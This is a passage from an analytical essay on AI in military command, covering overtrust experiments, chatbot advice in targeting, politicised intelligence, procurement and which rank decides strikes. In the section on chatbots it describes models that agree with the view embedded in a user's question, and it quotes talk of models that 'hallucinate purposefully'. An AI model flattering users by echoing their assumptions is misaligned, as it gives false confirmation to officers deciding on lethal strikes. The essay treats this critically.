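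Other studies have found larger effects. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, cites an experiment in which humanlike features made people trust a self-driving vehicle more, and a robot study in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human face and gestures may matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in recognising pictures.

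The robot's perceived ability seems to have mattered more than its appearance. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying their decisions. Still, the pattern looks more like deference to a supposed expert than friendship with a humanlike machine.

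It was also more reasonable than the word "overtrust" implies. Like the civilians in the aircraft experiment, participants had good reason to follow an adviser they thought better than themselves, and they had little chance to discover that it wasn't. Suppose someone is right 65 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with their mistakes independent of each other. That person should expect disagreement in

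0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 41 per cent

of trials, or about five in 12. Random advice produced about six. Nobody could spot a useless adviser from one extra disagreement, and the researchers never told participants which answers were right.

The participants' mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was good at the job. An officer with a newly issued system and no record of its results is in much the same position. But the participants were students and members of the public, and their task was a memory test that, as the researchers say, did not resemble real military target identification.

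### Advice about whose lives matter more

The closest follow-up studied military cadets and asked about values instead of pictures. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then faced five options in an invented war. They could save all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million deaths, or save all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians, with four million deaths. The other three options were compromises.

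The adviser first recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest total deaths. This added no facts, since the cadets could already see the totals, but 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. In the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start.

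These advisers influenced a judgment about how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth, whereas Holbrook's robot influenced a prediction. But this study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they had second thoughts or guessed what the researchers wanted. With only 21 people in the human-adviser group, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the robot's influence and the human's. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested were similarly indifferent to whether advice came from a person or an AI.

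The cadets' comments show how an adviser can have influence without authority. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another, who had a human adviser, wrote, "He's an idiot." At most 8 per cent of explanations amounted to following orders. Many cadets instead gave the adviser's argument as their own, which suggests that an argument such as "this option kills fewer people" can persuade even people who think little of its source.

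People don't always defer to machines. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes research that found strong aversion to algorithmic advice in military targeting, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. People may therefore resist a machine most when the possible harm to civilians is obvious. This is reassuring, except when the machine is correctly advising them not to fire.

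### Chatbots that explain and agree

Language models give reasons more readily than Holbrook's robots did, and can answer objections. Whether this helps depends on the user's ability to check the reasons. An analyst who reads "This is a launcher because there are rails on the truck bed" knows where to look, but "This is consistent with known patterns of activity" sounds just as professional and gives the analyst nothing to check. An explanation may also not describe how the model actually reached its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that designs prompting people to verify the output reduce automation bias most, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

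A model that tends to agree with its user creates a different problem. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) warns that confirmatory evidence can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Similarly, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the robot's advice happened to match their answer, even though the advice was random.

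How much an agreement is worth depends on how easily the adviser could have disagreed. Suppose an officer is right about 70 per cent of vehicles and thinks that this one is hostile. An independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees. The probability that they are both right, given that they agree, is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90.

If the adviser is a chatbot that always adopts the view in the question, its agreement adds no information and the probability stays at 0.70. If it copies the officer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability rises to 0.78. The officer sees the same "yes" in both cases as from a fully independent adviser. A commander who needs a probability of 0.90 before striking might therefore approve a strike because a chatbot repeated the view in the question.

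The officer can avoid much of this by first writing down their own answer, then asking the chatbot a neutral question that doesn't reveal it. "What is this vehicle?" is better than "This is a launcher, isn't it?" The neutral question takes no longer to type, though a tired officer who wants reassurance may not think to ask it.

No experiment described here shows how often staff on military networks believe that chatbots understand things. The War College player who said "The machine said it was okay" treated one as an authority, but that is a single remark. Even people warning about AI models can describe them as if they had intentions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told a podcast in March 2026 that he worried about users becoming too dependent on one untrustworthy tool, and spoke of models that "hallucinate purposefully".

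### Whether "teammate" misleads

Military writers often describe this relationship as "human-machine teaming". Kahn and colleagues quote material saying that West Point teaches all its cadets "core skills in human–machine teaming". The objection to the phrase is that a teammate shares the team's aims, notices when a colleague has misunderstood, and answers for mistakes. Software may behave as if it did the first two, but it cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. Johnson quotes a 2012 US defence task force's warning that treating unmanned systems as moral agents distracts from writing proper rules of engagement.

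The word "teaming" can also hide who does what. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose a form of "human-AI teaming" in which machines observe, orient and act while a human supervises and keeps the authority to decide. They are clear about that authority, but "delegation" would better describe most of the arrangement. If Boyd was right that orientation governs the other stages, the human has handed over a large part of the decision.

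Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, goes further and describes the agency of such a team as the sum of human and artificial intelligence. This description leaves open whose view prevails when the two conflict. Layton recognises this and wants designers to choose deliberately how much weight each gets.

It is harder to show that calling a machine a "teammate" changes anyone's behaviour. Holbrook and colleagues introduced their robot as a partner, and most people deferred to it. But Kahn and colleagues presented their adviser as a team member, and the cadets still rejected most of its wrong advice. Neither experiment varied the label, so their results don't show what effect it had. A researcher could cheaply settle much of the question by giving the same advice to two groups of officers and calling its source a "teammate" in one and a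 "tool" in the other.

Carpenter's interviews suggest that experienced users can call a robot a "teammate" without thinking of it as a human one. One airman told her that robots "almost become like a team member", but added that losing one was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded. Bomb-disposal team members expected one another, but not robots, to offer opinions during a mission and critique it afterwards. Their robots failed visibly, though, by stopping or hitting a wall. A language model's errors are often as well written as its correct answers, so its users get fewer reminders that it is a machine.

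*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a "humans-as-handlers" approach to autonomous and opaque systems. The term "handler" is useful because it implies an unequal relationship. The handler of a working dog has to know what the dog is good at and is responsible for what it does, even if the two are fond of each other.

There is still a good case for a social interface. Cappuccio and colleagues (2021) argue that soldiers must coordinate quickly with autonomous machines, and do so partly by interpreting the machines' behaviour in terms of goals and intentions. A soldier who sees a drone turn back from a ridge and thinks "it's avoiding the radar" can react at once, without knowing anything about its code. This shortcut fails if the drone is turning back because its battery is low, so it works best when designers make the machine's behaviour easy to interpret correctly.

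Conversation with an AI can also bring out disagreement. The brigade staff at Fort Polk used AI to raise awkward questions about their plan, which is easier in ordinary language than with a map full of boxes. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, because their cadets' views shifted one way after one argument and back after the other. An assistant could set out the case for shelling the far bank of a river beside the case for sparing the people who live there. The officer would still have to choose between them, whether the staff call the software a teammate or a tool.

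## Politicised intelligence and bureaucratic interests

Even the best case against a plan does little good if nobody dares to show it to the commander. Johnson's second group of factors covers organisations where people are afraid to do so because leaders have made their wishes known, agencies protect their own interests, or relations between politicians and officers have soured.

### Direct pressure, shared assumptions and selective use

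Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicisation as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. This is a little narrower than bending analysis towards what leaders or organisations want to hear. Direct politicisation occurs when a leader pressures an agency to change a conclusion, or appoints a chief who will reach the conclusion the leader wants. Rovner found few clear cases of such pressure and thinks appointments are more common because they carry less political risk.

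In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) gives a small example from her career as an intelligence analyst. In Baghdad in March 2005, she had prepared a graph that showed attacks rising. A general sat down at her laptop and deleted the graph. He was due to speak to the president within the hour, so he told her to print what was left, and she did.

Leaders can also get their way through hints. Paul O'Neill, a former US treasury secretary whom Rovner quotes, said, "You don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt." Subordinates who know what a leader wants to justify will often supply the justification.

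Sometimes leaders don't even need to hint at the conclusion they want, because analysts already share their beliefs. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli leaders and military intelligence agreed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Front-line commanders gave warnings from 24 September, but Israel took its first steps towards mobilisation only on 5 October, the day before the attack. Rovner calls this "excessive harmony" and doesn't count it as politicisation. The political scientist Richard Betts uses a wider definition, "the shaping of analytical conclusions to conform to policy predispositions", which includes analysts who slant their work without realising it.

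A leader can also leave the analysis unchanged but use only the parts that suit them. Rovner treats this cherry-picking as politicisation when analysts learn from it which answers are acceptable, and otherwise as a way of ignoring the analysts.

Rovner argues that leaders politicise intelligence, even though they are free to ignore it, because they need it to persuade other people. A leader who has publicly committed to a disputed policy and faces organised opposition at home gains a lot from the support of an agency with access to secrets and a reputation for independence. Software has a similar reputation, since people tend to assume that a program has no politics. If Rovner is right, leaders seeking support for a war will also want AI analysis that favours it.

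### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In 2002 the US government argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. US intelligence largely agreed. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The evidence that leaders pressed analysts to reach this conclusion is circumstantial. The historian John Prados found that the CIA's language about Iraq became much more ominous after 2001, although the agency had little new information, and he inferred that policymakers must have pushed for the change. Rovner points out that other explanations also fit. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so analysts had to guess at its weapons from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, and his past ambitions made the worst-case guess look reasonable. Pressure and shared assumptions could both have contributed.

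Selective use is easier to document. According to Curlee, a Pentagon unit called the Office of Special Plans sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels. The public heard the fabrications of a source code-named Curveball and a disputed judgment that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, while the analysts' dissents stayed secret. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner explained that politicised estimates sound so certain because people who want to win an argument have no use for expressions of doubt.

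### Bending a machine's answer

These disputes now extend to assessments of air strikes. After the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a "preliminary", "low confidence" assessment that the damage was less than President Trump had claimed. Betts (2025) recounts in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that the administration repudiated it, and Curlee writes that the administration fired the agency's director over such assessments.

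Imagine that software had made the assessment, in an invented campaign whose leader has announced that air strikes destroyed two-thirds of the 400 missile launchers they hit. The software examines pictures of each launcher and estimates the probability that it is destroyed. Its scores are accurate:

| Score | Launchers hit | Probably destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 114 |
| 0.60 | 140 | 84 |
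| 0.20 | 140 | 28 |
| **Total** | **400** | **226** |

The best estimate is therefore 226 launchers, or 57 per cent. An official who wants a more favourable figure can get one most easily by changing the threshold, while keeping the same model and pictures. Counting every launcher that scores above 0.50 as destroyed gives 260, or 65 per cent, almost exactly what the leader announced. A threshold of 0.90 gives 120, or 30 per cent, which would suit an air force that wants money for more bombers.

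The definition of "destroyed" matters as much as the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 174 launchers that probably survived are damaged but will be firing again within a week. If the people who label the training pictures count such launchers as "destroyed", the best estimate of the number destroyed rises to 286, or 72 per cent, even though the threshold is unchanged.

The training data can distort the result even when no one is dishonest. If the pictures come from test ranges, where every target is real, the model may mistake a burnt decoy for a burnt launcher. Engineers and officers who all believe that the enemy doesn't use decoys won't think to collect pictures of them, just as Israel's analysts in 1973 saw no reason to plan for an Egyptian attack without bombers.

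Developers also need data to test the model against. Pilots' claims are available the same day, while a ground survey may take years. A model trained and tested on pilots' claims will learn to repeat their exaggerations, and the contractor can then truthfully report that the model agrees with the pilots 95 per cent of the time.

Finally, staff choose which outputs to send upward. If they run five models whose estimates scatter independently around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (about two-thirds fall within 5 points of it), the highest estimate will be about 6 points too high on average. Staff who pass on only that estimate mislead the leader, even though a model did produce it.

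An official using a language model can instead slant the question. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the senior body of US intelligence analysts, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request, says its wording nearly matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The analysts answered no, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user might have said yes.

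### Numbers, memos and logs

An analyst's memo is usually recognisable as someone's judgment because it has an author, describes its sources, and uses phrases such as "low confidence". US intelligence standards also provide for recording dissenting views. A figure of 65 per cent on a commander's screen may have none of these features, and it looks like a measurement. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note on China with no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources, and Curlee considers these gaps a warning sign. Few people would notice the same gaps behind a number on a dashboard.

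Software also can't refuse to change an assessment. When the director of national intelligence's chief of staff pressed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair to "rethink" the Venezuela judgment, the acting chair held firm, and the director had him walked out of the building. His resistance made the pressure conspicuous. Software can't resist when someone lowers a threshold from 0.90 to 0.50, though the engineer who has to make the change may object.

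There is also a good argument that AI analysis is harder to politicise in secret. Software has no career to protect, so hints have no effect on it. An official has to get someone to alter the system, and that change can leave a record. Written records helped to expose the pressure in the Venezuela case. Just Security reports that emails showed the chief of staff asking for a revision so that the assessment could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning the director or the president. A proper log would be better evidence than emails, because an inspector could run the same pictures at both thresholds and see the count of destroyed launchers rise from 120 to 260, whereas nobody can rerun an analyst's thinking from 2002 with the pressure removed.

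How much a log reveals depends on what went wrong. It would easily show a changed threshold. It would show that staff had chosen one model out of five only if it also recorded the four runs they discarded. It would not show that the pictures of decoys were missing, because nobody had changed anything.

A log also rarely shows why someone made a change. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, edited analyses closely and sent many back for revision. His supporters thought he was improving sloppy work, but some analysts thought he wanted more hawkish conclusions. Officers could have the same argument about a change to a threshold. Somebody independent also has to read the log. Curlee complains that in US intelligence, the official who investigates charges of politicisation reports to the office that may be applying the pressure. A logged system is probably easier to audit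 than a human analyst, but only if the government allows the audit.

### Separate databases and software bought without its users

Bureaucratic inertia can make intelligence go wrong even when no leader wants a particular answer. Organisations tend to keep routines, budgets and boundaries that no longer serve their purpose. Agencies hold on to data partly to protect their sources and partly because data give them influence. Rovner quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wrote that "power in a culture of secrecy frequently derives from withholding secrets."

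The danger for a targeting staff is that databases can conflict without anyone noticing. One agency may list a building as a clinic while the file that feeds the targeting software still lists it as a barracks. If the two aren't connected, the officer sees a barracks and no sign of the conflict. Accounts of the 2026 strike at Minab in Iran also describe an unconnected database.

The best-documented cases of inertia are in procurement. In *Machine Failing*, which traced the troubles of the *Vincennes* and Patriot partly to software design, Jeffrey Ding blames the "waterfall" method of buying software. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, as soldiers did with Patriot's upgrades. Contractors with waterfall contracts have little reason to risk losing them by proposing another method, and senior procurement officials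 have worked with waterfall throughout their careers.

In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks. The system's timing drifted when the computer ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a fix. They gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it, and nobody asked the crews, who could have corrected them.

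The destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. In backup mode, sailors at different stations could take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. When it surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Fatigue and poor training also contributed to the collision. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but kept the contractor.

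Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. The number of flights overloaded the program, but the developers were in touch with its users and fixed it within 12 hours. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people. The contrast is persuasive, but the sample is small. All the cases are American, the airlift lasted only 17 days, and Ding did not look at waterfall systems that worked safely, so the study can't show how much more dangerous the waterfall method is.

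### The people between developers and users

Asking users what they want is not enough, because users and developers may barely understand each other. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, examine "integrators", the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They write about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but a headquarters needs integrators too. When an engineer sets a display threshold of 0.75 to reduce clutter, an integrator should ask whether the commander agrees with the trade-off.

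Integrators often have little power. Some are temporary contractors, while their users may be ministers or generals. An integrator who thinks a minister is misreading a score may say nothing, and the minister can overrule or dismiss one who speaks up. The usual testing methods don't help much either, because a system for deciding on war has only a handful of users, who change with each government.

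It is also hard to prove an integrator right. Müller and colleagues compare AI with secret codes, which have clearly failed if the enemy can read the messages. In 1942 American codebreakers tricked the Japanese navy into confirming that "AF" stood for Midway, which helped the United States win the battle there. But a government that attacks first because software classified troop movements as preparation for war will never know what would have happened if it had waited. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Japan kept trusting its codes and lost Admiral Yamamoto a year later after the Americans intercepted another message, though Japan could in principle have discovered its mistake.

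The proposed remedies include compulsory training for integrators, required discussions between them and the users, and a status that reflects the importance of their work. The paper also sets out ten "pillars" of responsible integration, ranging from the first decision to build a system through to emergency plans. These ideas seem sensible, but the argument rests on theory and historical examples rather than a study of integrators at work. It is therefore unclear how often integrators stay silent.

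### Orders to adopt AI quickly

In a democracy, elected leaders and their appointees have the authority to decide how much risk to accept, and officers should be able to tell them frankly what the risk is. An order to adopt a technology quickly can make it harder for officers to be frank.

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in law, and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

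That sentence is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because it weighs one kind of mistake against another. A defence secretary has the authority to make it. But the sentence covers both programs that draft travel forms and programs that rank targets, and the right weighting for the first is surely wrong for the second. An officer who wants three more months of tests now has to argue against declared policy, before a board whose name implies that the tests are a barrier. Betts writes that in 2025 Trump's appointees fired or refused to promote several generals and admirals because of their opinions on policy, which probably discouraged officers from making such arguments.

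The strategy also has merits. Delay can kill people, as it did when the Patriot software went unfixed. Hegseth ordered developers to collect operators' feedback within days and to build systems from replaceable parts, so that the department depends less on any one contractor. These measures address much of Ding's criticism. Components must also list their data in shared catalogues and have seven days to justify any refusal to release data to the Pentagon's AI office. *January 9 Memoranda*, a summary of the orders issued that day, describes a companion plan to rebuild the Pentagon's main data system around a single "War Data Platform".

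Ding, though, recommends involving users early to find hazards, and warns that the Pentagon usually promotes fast software development for efficiency instead. Continuous updates may also be wrong for systems such as nuclear command. Even in an ordinary headquarters, each new model makes obsolete some of what staff had learned about the old one's mistakes.

Hegseth's order on "model objectivity" could reduce politicisation or increase it. It tells officials to write benchmarks for objectivity and use them as a main criterion for buying models, to exclude any whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Questions about a missile's range would make a useful benchmark. But if officials included the question about Venezuela and the gang, their preferred answer would help determine which models the armed forces could buy. The order's design creates this risk, but that does not mean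 the benchmarks include such a question.

In March 2026, with Maven already in wide use against Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives a system an established place in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described the timetable as ambitious. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Feinberg promised "stable funding" and integration across the department. According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo also provides for rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, and puts the Army in charge of all Maven contracts.

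Permanent status could therefore provide funding for the checks that a hurried project skips. It also makes the system harder to abandon, because budgets, training courses and careers come to depend on it. The inertia that once slowed new software may now protect Maven from a better replacement or an unwelcome test result.

### Counting bodies and counting users

Leaders who order rapid change want to see progress, so their subordinates look for something to count. The inflated counts of enemy dead in Vietnam were one result. But a death toll suggests progress only when compared with the size of the enemy's forces, and there was also pressure to lower that estimate. In 1967, as Curlee recounts, General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates of enemy strength over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later showed that the reduced estimates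 were too low.

When two such distortions enter the same forecast, their errors multiply. An army that reports killing 5,000 enemy soldiers a month, and believes it faces 200,000 with no new recruits, would expect to need 40 months to win. If it is really killing 2,500 a month and facing 400,000, it needs 160 months, four times as long, even though each number was wrong only by a factor of two.

AI creates many new things to count, including users, targets processed and plans generated. Under the Department of War's strategy, future funding will depend mainly on measures of both "usage" and "mission impact". Impact is the right thing to measure, but usage is much easier. A staff that rejects half of 500 suggested targets and telephones a patrol about the rest may look like a slow adopter compared with one that approves all 500 in a morning.

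The strategy also orders a funding review of exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI. An army has to run some exercises without AI to learn what its officers can still do unaided, but commanders who expect to lose funding for these exercises will probably stop running them.

### Over-trust as an organisational choice

When an organisation's procedures require operators to trust software more than it deserves, as the Army's did with Patriot, Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation rather than the operator's automation bias. Even a procedure that doesn't mention trust can lead operators to rely too much on software.

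A rule might require officers to write a justification for each target they reject but let them approve one with a click. If an officer has 200 targets to clear by noon and each justification takes five minutes, rejecting 40 of them would take more than three hours. The officer would approve nearly everything, including a bread van, despite doubting the software. A course on automation bias would teach this officer nothing new, because the approvals come from the time pressure and not from trust in the software.

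The distinction also affects who takes the blame. The Navy punished the officers of the *McCain* but not the people who had bought and designed its controls. An inquiry into a wrongly approved target could easily do the same, since the log would include the name of the officer who clicked approve but perhaps not that of whoever wrote the rule.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with teams could test the effect of procedures. An army could give two similar groups of officers the same software, targets and planted errors, and require one group to justify each rejection and the other to justify each approval. If the second group caught many more of the errors, the army would have good reason to rewrite its procedures before retraining its officers.

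## Which level of command ends up deciding

Whoever writes an army's procedures also decides which rank may approve a strike. Western armies usually say they want junior leaders to decide as much as possible. They call this mission command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. For example, a colonel might tell a captain to hold a bridge until dawn and let the captain choose whether to dig in on the near bank or cross the river, instead of saying where each platoon should stand.

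Johnson thinks mission command depends on trust, a shared outlook and communication in both directions. It can also be faster, since a captain doesn't have to ask permission. He expects AI to damage mission command by giving junior leaders harder decisions and by showing senior commanders enough to tempt them to interfere.

### The strategic corporal

General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, gave the name "strategic corporal" to a junior leader whose acts have strategic effects. *The Strategic Corporal* (Krulak, 1999) describes a fictional Corporal Hernandez, whose squad guards aid workers at a food distribution point in a war-torn capital. If someone in the crowd opens fire, Hernandez has seconds to decide whether to shoot back, and if he kills a child on camera, his government may have to abandon the mission.

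Krulak's answer was better training. *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (Defense One, 2018) reports that the Marines extended boot camp by ten days and added the Crucible, a 54-hour test in which hungry, sleepless recruits have to rely on one another. According to an article for the Modern War Institute, most of the nuance in Krulak's thinking has since disappeared outside the Marine Corps.

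Johnson doubts that training will be enough once AI is in use. Hernandez would also have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it is ethical, and whether the system needs adjusting, so he would need to be a military, political and technological "genius". This overstates the problem a little, since an army can prevent a corporal from changing the settings. But then the corporal must use a threshold someone else chose. Johnson also fears that junior leaders in a hurry will change the settings without permission and end up working against their superiors' aims.

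Even without AI, junior leaders can have good information and still make the wrong decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

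### The tactical general

The opposite figure is the "tactical general", a senior commander who directs small actions from afar. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching Predator drone footage, concluded that a compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike, and chose the size of the bomb.

The general was proud of this, with some reason. He would have to answer for any civilian deaths, and nobody knew his intentions better than he did. A commentary from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that fear of micromanagement kept successful tactics from spreading in Iraq and Afghanistan, because it made senior officers reluctant to impose them on brigade commanders.

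But Singer asks who was doing the general's job while he watched the footage. The captains and majors he had bypassed could not decide strategy for him. At two hours per strike, a general who did nothing else for 12 hours could supervise six strikes, or 0.6 per cent of the daily total in a campaign with 1,000 targets a day.

Generals can also misread what they see. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan called for Americans to be there. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks looked at a digital map, saw no Iraqi units near some of his own, and angrily concluded that those troops were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small for the map to display.

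This problem is older than AI. Defense One (2017) claims that every improvement in information technology, such as the telegraph and the radio, has centralised control. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, told an audience that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". Singer's evidence is mostly stories from officers who resented the interference, so it can't show how often generals watched without interfering.

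### When both shifts happen at once

Johnson leaves open whether tactical generals will complement strategic corporals or conflict with them. If generals interfere now, junior leaders may be less capable later. A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that he worried about the lieutenant who learns to think "the guys in the back are smarter" and then becomes a colonel with no experience of deciding. That officer may have to decide alone if an enemy jams the network. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that armies in Ukraine find and hit each other's command posts mainly by detecting their radio and network traffic. A general who directs a platoon by video may therefore have to stop transmitting during a battle, or may be killed.

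Moving a decision up or down the chain of command can also leave it with someone who lacks relevant knowledge. Suppose software marks a missile launcher beside a clinic. A corporal nearby knows that the clinic reopened last week, which isn't in the database. A general at headquarters knows that a ceasefire will begin in the morning, so destroying one more launcher hardly matters. If either decides without the other's information, the decision will overlook a reason not to strike.

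Requiring both the corporal and the general to approve should solve the problem, but only if they talk to each other. Otherwise, the corporal may assume headquarters had a good reason to send the target, while the general may assume the people on the spot would object if anything were wrong. Both can then approve without either having decided that the launcher was worth the risk to the clinic.

### Where decisions have moved so far

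AI could help information move both up and down the chain of command. A general who needs two hours to watch the footage of a strike can review six strikes in 12 hours. If a summary took two minutes to read, the general could review 360. A corporal could also see intelligence that used to stay at headquarters. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) quotes Army and industry speakers who said in November that AI might speed intelligence in both directions, though many units aren't organised to use it.

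Access to Maven has spread down the ranks, as the Marine Corps' new accounts show. But a sergeant who sees the same map as a general doesn't have the general's authority, and public reports rarely give the rank of the person who approved a strike.

Some decisions may be leaving the chain of command. The 18th Airborne Corps' small targeting staff matched a much larger cell from the Iraq war. Many people in that cell must have spent their time moving data around, but some also made small choices, such as dropping a doubtful report before it reached anyone senior. Software now filters and ranks the reports, so those choices may no longer be made at any level of command.

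What little is public about command decisions in the Iran war concerns senior officers. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story. If the report is accurate, the system issued warnings and people with enough authority to set them aside did so. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July, citing three sources, that leaders had held off ordering the usual intelligence review. That review could help establish who knew what.

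### Why another approval may not add safety

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and safeguards make a complex system more complex, and so can create new kinds of accident. His argument gives reason to doubt an obvious remedy after a bad strike, which is to require one more signature.

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It uses two properties of a system, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident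 that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

A targeting network could easily have both. Suppose a clerk mistypes a building's coordinates. Within minutes the error passes into a target list, a ranking and a proposed strike, and the screens all match because they draw on the same entry. When analysts carried printouts between systems, the delay gave someone a chance to notice. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that automation can remove this slack, by which it means the time, visibility and opportunity for people to intervene.

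Perrow's theory also explains why it is hard to choose the right level of command. Complex systems need decisions made by people close to the problem, who can see what is odd about it, while tightly coupled systems need central control, so that someone can stop a failure before it spreads. An army can't fully do both. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising reduces coupling but adds complexity, and centralising does the reverse. Johnson uses Perrow to warn against tactical generals, but by Johnson's own account, Perrow also rejected handing decisions to lower levels as a cure for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The theory therefore gives little support to relying on strategic corporals instead.

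The political scientist Scott Sagan examined a similar question in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, where he gave three reasons why more guards at nuclear sites might produce less security. The guards may share a weakness (common-mode error), leave the work to one another (social shirking), or take more risks because they feel safer (overcompensation).

The first two apply directly to approvals. Suppose the software makes 100 errors and one officer, checking alone, catches 80 of them. The number that get through after the army adds a second officer depends on how the two work:

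| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One officer, who catches 80% | 20 |
| Two independent officers, who each catch 80% | 4 |
| Two officers who see the same data and miss the same errors | 20 |
| Two officers who rely on each other, so that the first catches 50% and the second 20% of the rest | 40 |

In the last row, the second signature doubles the number of errors, but a second check can also be very useful, as the second row shows. These figures are invented. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only the need to think carefully about the number of guards. More guards could still make a plant much safer.

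### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

A theory that says accidents are inevitable is hard to prove wrong. If a command network runs for ten years without a disaster, the network's critics can say one is still to come. Silvast and Kelman (2013) make this point in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* and add that whether an event fits the theory depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the targeting software, a strike based on an old map may be a simple input error. If it also includes the agency that drew the map, the same strike may count as an accident caused by the system's complexity. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because designers often ignore its warning.

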